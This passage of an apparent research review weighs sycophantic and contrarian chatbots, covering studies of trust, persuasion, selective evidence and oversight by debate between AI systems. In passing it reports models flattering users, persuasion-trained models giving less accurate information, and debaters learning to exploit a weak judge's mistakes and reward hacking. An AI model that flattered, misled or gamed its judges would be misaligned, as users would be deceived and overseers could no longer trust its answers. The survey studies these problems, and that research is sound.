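Sun and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people talk about driverless cars with a chatbot that used either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Half of the chatbots adapted to the user's opinion, and the other half kept giving both pros and cons. People rated the complimentary chatbot as less authentic when it adapted than when it stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03 out of 7), but they rated the neutral chatbot as more authentic when it adapted (4.09 against 3.71). In a statistical model, these impressions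 appeared to carry over to people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to keep using it.

The participants' comments suggest that this may be because agreement is most convincing when nothing else about the reply looks like an attempt to please. One man whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him thought it did so because his points were good, but 26 people whose chatbot both complimented and agreed with them were sceptical. One of them compared it to a "yes man".

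These results need some caution too, because the difference in tone was hard to notice. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one on a seven-point scale. The balanced chatbot also didn't oppose anyone, so the experiment compared agreement with even-handedness, not with disagreement.

Sun and Wang left out a hostile chatbot because they were studying sycophancy and regarded hostility as a separate phenomenon that needs its own theory. They also thought a hostile condition would be unrealistic, because developers train commercial chatbots to avoid hostile language and the problem OpenAI had identified in GPT-4o was excessive flattery.

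Those are good reasons for a study of sycophancy. But a study of contrarian models most needs a chatbot that disagrees with the user warmly and one that disagrees coldly, and both conditions are missing.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* also hints that people respond differently to different parts of flattery. Its participants read other people's conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots on measures including trust, whether the chatbot could be a friend, and whether they would want to use it. They tended to rate chatbots more favourably if they seemed excited and less favourably if they seemed obsequious, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. A contrarian model might therefore keep some goodwill by sounding enthusiastic about the conversation. However, the participants had no stake in the conversations and may have been quicker to notice flattery than the people being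 flattered.

### Coming back

Trust ratings don't measure which assistant people would choose. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant rated their likelihood of using it for similar questions 13% higher than those who had talked to the non-sycophantic one. These ratings record only stated intentions, and each person had tried just one assistant.

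Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people compare three assistants, labelled only as Models A, B and C. Each person described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then had a short conversation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant. The reported test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by 125 and 102 people, but not which count belongs to which assistant, so at least a fifth of participants preferred the challenging one.

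People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. Many people seem to have chosen the conversation they enjoyed more without thinking its advice was better.

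The comments about objectivity differ from those in the study by Cheng and colleagues, where people described both assistants as objective about equally often. People may recognise flattery more easily after talking to an assistant that doesn't flatter. If so, experiments that give each person only one assistant could underestimate how much people value disagreement. But most people in the choice study still preferred the sycophantic assistant after trying the alternatives.

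In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues asked each person to hold 12 conversations with one assistant, which was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people in the other two groups. Even so, dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, and 84.3% of all participants completed all 12 conversations.

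However, the participants were paid, with a $10 bonus for completing every session. The trial therefore shows that people will put up with a challenging assistant for three weeks under those conditions, but not that they would choose to use one. The conversation lengths in Naveed and Fain's study have the same limitation. People exchanged about as many messages with the objective persona as with the ordinary model (3.57 versus 3.38 per discussion), but the instructions asked for at least four, and a fault in the interface let some people stop sooner.

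The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. None of the experiments shows what happens when people are unpaid and free to switch to another assistant. Some might come to value an assistant whose objections kept turning out to be right, but others might stop using it before they could tell.

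### Relying on an assistant when it is right

A drop in trust is sometimes justified. A true contrarian deserves little trust on matters of judgment, because its verdict depends only on what the user said. But users also trusted the objective persona less than the ordinary model, even though the persona was better at sticking to correct answers and so deserved more trust. Researchers therefore can't tell from a trust rating alone whether users were right to doubt the assistant.

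An experimenter could measure appropriate reliance by using questions with known answers. Each person would answer alone, see the assistant's advice and then answer again. The experimenter would count how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. A good disagreeing assistant would raise the first rate without lowering the second. None of the chatbot experiments described here measured both rates.

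The second experiment by Naveed and Fain comes closest to answering this question, because it measured whether people made good use of criticism. In it, 198 people wrote two emails, one a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised each after at least two rounds of feedback. Those advised by the objective persona added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary model and 6.7 for the milder of the two sycophantic personas. Only the last difference, between 14.7 and 6.7 words, was significant.

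The extra words didn't noticeably improve the emails. An AI grader that wasn't told which persona had given the feedback scored them from 0 to 5, and the adjusted final score was 0.03 points higher with the objective persona than with the ordinary model. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.13 to 0.18, makes a large benefit unlikely. The emails were short and simple, though, so a tougher critic may have had few flaws to find.

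In the three-week trial, people were more willing to act on advice from the sycophantic assistant than from the neutral or challenging ones. This may have been a mistake, because Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen topics in which the user was considering or had already done something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. They also found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. But they did not measure which advice was correct, so the result does not show whether people relied on the assistant wisely.

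### When a different opinion helps

In theory, an assistant can be more useful if its mistakes differ from the user's. Suppose a forecaster predicts 60 and the true figure is 50. An AI that also predicts 60 only makes the forecaster more confident in the error. An AI that predicts 40 is just as wrong, but the average of the two predictions is 50.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a condition. They consider a person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is and wants to be sure that using it will help. In the simplest version, all errors follow a normal distribution and the person wants to minimise the average squared error. Giving the AI's prediction some positive weight is guaranteed to help if and only if

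γ < δ · *n*,

where:

- γ is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's errors that the person thinks possible. It is positive when the two tend to err in the same direction.
- δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth that the person thinks possible.
- *n* is the share of the variance in the person's own estimates that is noise.

If δ is 0.4 and half of the variance is noise, the person can tolerate any γ below 0.2. If the AI's and the person's errors are unrelated or tend to be opposite, any AI that is reliably somewhat informative (δ above zero) is good enough. If their errors tend to coincide, the AI must be more accurate or the person less accurate. Byun and Wilder describe this last case as the AI moving from complementing the person's judgment toward replacing it.

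When people and language models made predictions on forecasting and social science questions, their errors were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Changing the prompt, for example by telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed, reduced the correlation considerably but didn't consistently remove it.

Looking for what others have missed is different from opposing whatever the user says. Suppose a contrarian always forecasts the opposite of the user's estimate, such as a 5% fall when the user predicts a 5% rise. Its errors would tend to go in the opposite direction from the user's, which is desirable under the theory. But if the user knows anything about the subject, the contrarian's forecasts will be negatively related to the truth, so δ will be below zero. The forecasts would also give the user no new information, since users can reverse the sign of their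 own estimates.

A contrarian chatbot might do better than this in practice because it gives arguments as well as a verdict, and those arguments can contain facts the user didn't know. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-finding experiment, the contradicting chatbot helped people more than the ordinary one but less than the one that ignored their guesses, which is consistent with both parts of this reasoning.

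## Do contrarian models change people's minds?

Contrarian models change people's minds a little, at least on politics. After a short conversation with a chatbot that argues against their views, people tend to hold those views slightly less strongly than people who chatted about something else. The facts in the replies seem to matter more than the disagreement itself. The case that automatic disagreement also brings people closer to the truth is weak.

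Nearly all the chatbots in these experiments were ordinary models given written instructions. One large study also trained models to persuade, but none of the studies trained a model to disagree.

### Arguing about gun control

The three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* come closest to testing a contrarian model. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans each had a short discussion with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was instructed to affirm the person's view of gun control, and the disagreeable version to question it and open the person up to other perspectives. An ordinary version discussed gun control without special instructions, and a control version talked about owning cats and dogs. People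 rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the discussion.

The next experiment repeated this with GPT-5, 1,019 people and three other topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare). The last experiment had 1,183 people and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the ordinary chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that didn't.

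Like a contrarian, the disagreeable chatbot had to challenge both supporters and opponents of gun control. But it was instructed to broaden people's views, so it could concede a point.

According to Tech Policy Press, the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control chatbot did, and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The sycophantic chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These are small changes on a topic where most people have already heard the arguments. The ordinary GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

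According to the abstract, disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. The 2.28-point fall directly supports the claim about extremity, because the comparison group never discussed politics. But the main result of the experiment on facts compares the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots with each other. Flattery alone could have caused the difference between them, so that result by itself can't show that disagreement softened anyone's views.

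The disagreeable chatbots influenced people even though people preferred the sycophantic ones. People saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports a similar result from an earlier study of GPT-3. The people who least accepted the scientific consensus rated the chatbot lower than everyone else did, yet moved 6% closer to the consensus. Some of that movement may have happened only because extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer the same question twice.

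### Firm objections and receptive ones

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) compared chatbots that opposed people's politics bluntly with chatbots that did so with some tact, in two experiments with American adults. The first included 508 Democrats and Republicans, and the second included 527 people chosen to resemble the general population.

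Each person rated their position on four issues: the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. The researchers picked the issue on which the person was most extreme and asked for at least three sentences explaining their view. That text became the opening message of a conversation with GPT-4o-mini, in which the person had to send at least six messages. There were four versions of the chatbot:

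- The firm version gave counterarguments and avoided phrases that signal openness to the other side.
- The receptive version also gave counterarguments, but it hedged, acknowledged the person's points and avoided flatly negating them.
- The listening version did the same as the receptive one and ended every message by showing interest in the person's view, mostly through questions.
- The control version asked about the person's experience with firefighters.

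Hruschka and Appel measured extremity as the distance from the middle of an 11-point scale, from 0 to 5. Across both experiments, the firm chatbot reduced extremity by 0.28 standard deviations relative to the control, and the listening chatbot by 0.27, or about 0.3 points each. The four groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment alone, so the finding depends on combining the two experiments.

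Tone therefore had almost no effect on how far people's opinions moved, but a larger one on how they felt about people on the other side. The table gives the combined effects of the listening chatbot in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Listening chatbot compared with control | Listening chatbot compared with firm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion | 0.27 | no significant difference |
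| Warmer feelings toward people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Better opinion of their character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| More willing to talk to someone who disagrees | not compared | 0.29 |
| More willing to talk to the same chatbot again | not compared | 1.35 |

The firm chatbot seems to have left people roughly 0.3 standard deviations colder toward their opponents than a chat about firefighters did (see the row on warm feelings). Hruschka and Appel warn that unreceptive chatbots could fuel polarisation for this reason. The receptive version did not have this effect, but it didn't make people any warmer than the control either. Hruschka and Appel dropped it after the first experiment because its effects had not differed from those of the listening version, so it is hard to tell how much the questions added.

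The listening chatbot also made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong about the issue, but this explains only an estimated 0.04 points of the change in opinion on the five-point scale. When people then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, those who had talked to the listening chatbot were no more receptive than anyone else.

Making a contrarian model blunt doesn't seem to make it more persuasive, and it makes people dislike both the chatbot and their human opponents. Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the conversation, so their results don't show whether any change lasts.

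Their measure of extremity would count someone who swung from one end of the scale to the other as unchanged, and someone who moved from a well-supported position to a vague one as a success. Most of this research has the same limitation. Hruschka and Appel deliberately chose issues where moving toward the middle seemed reasonable, and they say it would be a bad goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise undemocratic. But a contrarian model would push users toward the middle on any issue, even users who are certain that smoking causes cancer.

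### Why evidence that fits a belief misleads

Measuring whether people get closer to the truth requires a question with a right answer. Batista and Griffiths used one in their number-rule experiment. They begin by arguing that agreeable evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational person.

Suppose someone has seen some data *d*₀ and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability *p*(*h*|*d*₀). They settle on a guess, *h*\*, and tell a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws its examples *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on from the real process. After *n* examples, the person's belief in each explanation is given by

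log *p*(*h*|*d*₀, …, *d*ₙ) = log *p*(*h*|*d*₀) + Σ log *p*(*d*ᵢ|*h*) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every explanation. The sum grows with each example, and it favours whichever explanation best predicts what really happens. With enough examples the person will find the truth, provided it was among the explanations they considered.

A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from *p*(*d*|*h*\*) instead, meaning that it picks what the person would expect to see if the guess were right. A person who believes these are ordinary examples will become more confident in the guess each time. But the examples depend on the guess and not on the world. Batista and Griffiths show that if people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, then

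E[*p*(*h*|*d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h*|*d*₀),

where E is the average over all the guesses people might make and all the examples they might then receive. If 60 people in 100 would have guessed wrongly before talking to the chatbot, about 60 will still guess wrongly afterwards, and they will be surer of themselves. The argument doesn't require anyone to be biased or vain. It requires only that people misunderstand how the chatbot chose its examples.

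The hidden rule in the experiment was that all three numbers are even, but many people would guess that the numbers go up by two. The confirming chatbot could then offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule, while the contradicting chatbot could offer 2-8-14, which fits only the rule. People rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each of three rounds.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
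|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Without regard to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The contradicting chatbot clearly made people less confident than the confirming one did, which was an improvement in itself because most of them were wrong. It is much less clear whether contradiction helped people find the rule, since the difference in the share who found it (14.1% versus 8.4%) was not statistically significant. A contrarian model may therefore be better at weakening a wrong belief than at helping people find the right one.

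Examples chosen without regard to the guess lowered people's confidence more than examples chosen to contradict it. One likely reason is that the contradicting chatbot targeted only the current guess. After seeing 2-8-14, someone can drop "goes up by two" and adopt "goes up in equal steps", which is also wrong. An arbitrary set of even numbers such as 40-6-18 rules out both guesses. The size of the difference is a little uncertain, because 16% of the people who saw arbitrary examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones.

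Batista and Griffiths note that their task was abstract and had low stakes. People have stronger prior beliefs about politics, so the same examples might change those beliefs less.

### Evidence chosen to oppose a belief is biased too

A contrarian chatbot might select real evidence purely to oppose the user. Suppose, for example, that ten independent studies have tested whether a supplement helps people sleep. Each study has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the supplement works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The chatbot knows all ten results but shows the user only three. A contrarian chatbot picks three that go against the user's view, while a sycophantic one picks three that support it.

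One user starts out 80% sure that the supplement works, which is odds of 4 to 1. The contrarian shows this user three unfavourable results. If the user takes them at face value, each one multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, and the odds fall to

4 × (3/7)³ ≈ 0.31,

or a probability of 24%.

That calculation would be right if the chatbot had picked three studies at random. But it went looking for unfavourable results, and ten studies will often include three of them even if the supplement works. The chance of at least three is 61.7% if it works and 99.8% if it doesn't. A user who knows how the chatbot selects evidence should use those figures instead:

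4 × (0.617 / 0.998) ≈ 2.5,

or a probability of 71%.

The table repeats both calculations for a user who starts out 20% sure, and for the sycophant.

| Chatbot | Belief at the start | Evidence taken at face value | Allowing for the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 80% | 98% | 87% |
| Sycophantic | 20% | 2% | 13% |
| Contrarian | 80% | 24% | 71% |
| Contrarian | 20% | 76% | 29% |

The sycophantic model moves trusting users' beliefs further apart, while the contrarian model makes them swap beliefs almost exactly. Both users could have heard about the same ten studies, and every result the contrarian model showed them could have been genuine, but neither user's new belief is better founded than the old one.

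Users who know how a contrarian chatbot selects its evidence change their views much less than users who don't. How much they should change their views depends on how much evidence the chatbot had to choose from. If it had a hundred studies, it could almost always find three that support either side, so those three should barely affect a user's view.

A contrarian model is most informative when it finds little evidence for its side. If it searches all ten studies and finds only one unfavourable result, the odds that the supplement works rise from 4:1 to more than 3,500:1. In practice, though, users rarely know how many studies exist or how thoroughly the model searched, and a model that runs out of real evidence may invent some.

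### Do people make the discount?

Telling people that a chatbot is biased seems to change what they think of it more than it changes its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic GPT-4o set up like the one Cheng and colleagues had used. One group saw no label, and a second was told in a banner only that the chatbot was an AI. The other two groups were warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these was also told that this can harm relationships and well-being.

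The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people's belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and their willingness to repair the conflict hardly changed. The confidence intervals include a drop of up to 0.2 standard deviations in this belief, so the warnings may have helped a little.

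Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several explanations. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't change, or people may assume that the warning applies to others. A simpler explanation is that the warning may have been too vague. The banner said that the chatbot "may agree" with users, but its instructions were to take their side every time. A vague warning gives people a reason to be suspicious, but not enough information to judge how much to discount the chatbot's agreement.

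It isn't known whether labels would work better for a contrarian. People might need them less, given how readily they described the disagreeable political chatbots as biased. But those chatbots still softened people's views, which suggests that noticing a bias and correcting for it are different skills here too. (The 2026 paper on warnings still cites the 2025 preprint of the political study, so these remain the latest results from it.)

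### Opposition or facts?

The political experiments with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini tested whether disagreement can change people's attitudes without facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots only validated or only disagreed, Tech Policy Press reports no difference in attitudes, though validation did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation. So a chatbot that says "I think you're wrong about guns" and stops there may annoy people without persuading them. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that disagreement alone has no effect, but any effect was probably smaller than that of the facts.

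The results for the firm and listening chatbots fit this account. The two had very different manners, but both supplied counterarguments and changed opinions by about the same amount. The account would also explain why people can be persuaded by a chatbot they consider biased, since a fact can be worth knowing even if it comes from a biased source. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers behind another persuasion study, reports little evidence that people changed their minds because the source was an AI.

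The best-known evidence that facts can change people's minds comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same team found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence.

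This effect is much larger than the 2.28-point shift on political attitudes, though the two studies measured different things. One probable reason is that the chatbot was arguing for the truth. Most conspiracy theories make factual claims that someone with enough knowledge can rebut, and the chatbot was given the evidence each person found convincing. Views about gun control depend partly on values, which facts can't settle.

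GPT-4 Turbo also behaved differently from a contrarian when people named a conspiracy that really happened. The conversation did not reduce their belief in it, whereas a contrarian would have argued against it as hard as against a false one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a selective, well-informed model can change people's minds than that one opposing everybody can.

Factual claims can also persuade when they are wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual helped less. Training and prompting worked mainly by getting models to include more information in their replies,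 but they also systematically made that information less accurate.

This is a particular problem for a contrarian model, because it must argue against true beliefs as well as false ones. It should have plenty of accurate facts to cite when the user is wrong, but under pressure to be informative it will run out of them sooner when the user is right, and then it can either repeat itself or mislead. An experimenter who measures only how far people's beliefs moved could easily miss this.

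Personal conflicts may be an exception to the rule that opposition needs facts. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot had only the user's account of the dispute, yet people told they had been wrong were less convinced that they were right than people told they had been right. Still, a reply that asks how a friend felt about being left out of a party gives the user something new to think about without adding any facts. To find out whether the verdict matters by itself, researchers would need to compare that reply with one that says only "You were wrong to leave her out."

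## What do contrarian models show about oversight by debate?

In oversight by debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. One of them usually has to argue against the right answer, so debate is a natural use for a model that disagrees on command. Experiments suggest that hearing both sides can help human judges. AI judges benefit much less reliably, and in one set of tests, weak AI judges did better when the two sides were allowed to concede.

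Most of the debaters in these experiments were ordinary models told which side to defend. None was trained to oppose whatever claim it was given, although one study trained a different behaviour using a model prompted to be contrarian.

### The game and its premise

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to check directly. The game has five steps:

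1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which a person asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to check the point that decides the argument, rather than compare every fact about the two places.

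Oversight by debate depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater trained to win should learn to be honest, because an equally able opponent would expose any dishonesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the premise holds in a given setting.

Counting prime numbers illustrates how a weak judge could catch a strong liar in a debate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, too many to count by hand. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Those two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had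 no wrong count to pick.

The same idea can be written as a formula. Let *H*(*q*, *x*) mean that the judge accepts a claim about question *q* after reading argument *x*. A judge who hears only one system can confirm claims of the form

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

meaning that there is an argument the judge accepts. An opponent changes this to

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

meaning that there is an argument the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. Each further round adds another layer. In complexity theory, a fast judge who hears one argument can settle the problems in a class called NP. With long debates between perfect players, the same judge can settle those in PSPACE, which contains NP and is thought to be much larger.

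Real debaters are imperfect, and real judges make mistakes that *H* doesn't. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Because the judge read only pixels, the experiment didn't test whether debaters can mislead a judge with rhetoric.

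Later evidence on people is less encouraging. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether language models persuade people more easily of true claims than of false ones. Models gained less of an advantage from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did, and that advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. This result bears on how convincingly a model can lie, but debate also depends on how well an opponent can expose the lie.

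### One advocate or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up the early results by saying that judges were less accurate with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. People judging consultants often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had every reason to point out.

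In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debaters who had no hidden text but were more capable than the judge. In those cases, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

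Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. People chose the statement they believed before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy was essentially unchanged among people who heard from a single consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

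The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to that level. It finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group. Other participants read a debate and then answered a related question instead of the one debated. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

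Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it had little room to help and could lead them to abandon correct answers.

Consultancy is also easy for debate to beat if the experimenter orders half the consultants to defend a false answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops this requirement. A stronger model proposes an answer, and a critic examines it. The critic doesn't have to object, so it is closer to a selective model than to a contrarian one. Debate still helped weak judges decide which answers to reward.

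Debate was originally meant for training models, but researchers have only recently begun to test it for that. Carro and colleagues cite two such studies from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

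### Why experimenters assign the sides

In the original game, the two systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The reward for winning is supposed to keep them arguing. For example, if Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii mid-debate, she should lose. Ordinary assistants have no such reward, and their developers have trained them to be truthful and accommodating, so two of them may agree.

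Experimenters therefore tell each debater which side to take. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made debaters argue for the right answer exactly half the time, to imitate AI systems that can't be relied on to argue for the truth. Carro and colleagues (2026) also required each debater to keep to a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Without this rule, two models trained to be truthful might have ended up making the same claim in different words.

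A debater with an assigned side is closer to a stubborn model than to a contrarian, which would switch sides if its opponent did.

If one debater gives in, the judge has only one argument and a concession that seems to confirm it. That could be worse than consultancy, where the judge at least knows that nobody has challenged the answer.

Judges can also give in too easily. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that when debaters spoke in turn, an AI judge favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing of models. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges were similar, an outnumbered judge with the right answer gave it up more often than an outnumbered judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of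 different kinds of judges.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured how much agreeable debaters damage a debate. They studied debate as a way to improve answers. In their basic version, two or three models answer a question, read one another's answers and try again, and the debate succeeds if they all end up with the right answer. Debate used for oversight is meant to inform a weaker judge, so it succeeds if the judge picks the right side, even if the debaters never agree.

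Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate:

DCR = |(NA + ND + PD) ∩ PD₀| / |PD₀|

where:

- PD₀ is the set of questions on which the debaters disagree at the start and at least one of them is right.
- NA is the set on which they all end up with the same wrong answer.
- ND is the set on which they end up with different wrong answers.
- PD is the set on which they still disagree at the end and at least one is right.

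The term "collapse" is a little misleading, because it also covers disagreement that lasts to the end. Two stubborn debaters, one right and one wrong, would have a collapse rate of 100%. So would two perfect sycophants, because they would swap answers in every round.

The debaters were Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and each debate had five rounds. In some debates another copy of Qwen3 acted as judge and chose between the answers. The table gives the results for pairs on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

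| Debaters | Collapse rate, no judge | Collapse rate, with judge | Accuracy of the better model alone | Accuracy of the pair, no judge | Accuracy of the pair, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 81.7% | 41.3% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Two Llama | 86.4% | 41.2% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| One of each | 80.4% | 35.5% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 86.5% |

Without a judge, all three pairs did slightly worse than one model working alone. Adding a third debater lowered the collapse rate to between 43% and 52% and brought accuracy back to about the level of a single model.

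Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy for much of the collapse. They had GPT-5-mini rate how far each debater merely echoed the others, and these ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. The correlation is partly a result of the rating instructions, which count an unreasoned switch to another debater's answer as sycophantic. Sycophancy also grew in later rounds, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping debates after two or three rounds.

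The study varies sycophancy directly with eight system prompts. The level 8 prompt creates a "peacemaker" whose main goal is to please the other debaters, even if this makes it less accurate. The level 1 prompt creates a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy and honesty first, even if this means disagreeing. That makes the troublemaker a selective model, so the study has no contrarian arm.

Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst. On MMLU Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst combinations of prompts reached 5.9 percentage points when Qwen debated Llama. On CommonsenseQA, the gap was 3.1 points for Qwen and Llama and 1.9 points for two copies of Qwen.

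The best results usually came from combining peacemakers with troublemakers, and Yao and colleagues recommend such mixtures. Their reasoning is plausible, since a debate can end in agreement on the right answer only if the debater who is right holds out and the other is willing to change. But the evidence is thin. Each winner was the best of 45 or 81 combinations that often differed by only a few points, so some may have won by luck. On CommonsenseQA, the best combination for Qwen and Llama was two troublemakers. In a group of three, one peacemaker with two troublemakers did best.

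The judge's prompt made little difference. In the two groups that Yao and colleagues single out on CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed around 86% to 87% at all eight levels. One likely reason is that a judge told to please the debaters can't please both when they disagree. An agreeable judge might do more harm in oversight, where the judge knows less than the debaters and has fewer grounds for resisting a confident one.

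### Does a debater have to mean it?

A contrarian model often has to argue against what it would otherwise say. If insincere arguments are weaker, a debate between assigned sides could favour whichever answer the debaters already believe. That would help the judge if the debaters are right but mislead the judge if they are wrong.

To test this, Carro and colleagues first had to find out what the models believed. In the 2025 study, they put 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped those where any model changed its answer, leaving 145. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak way to measure belief.

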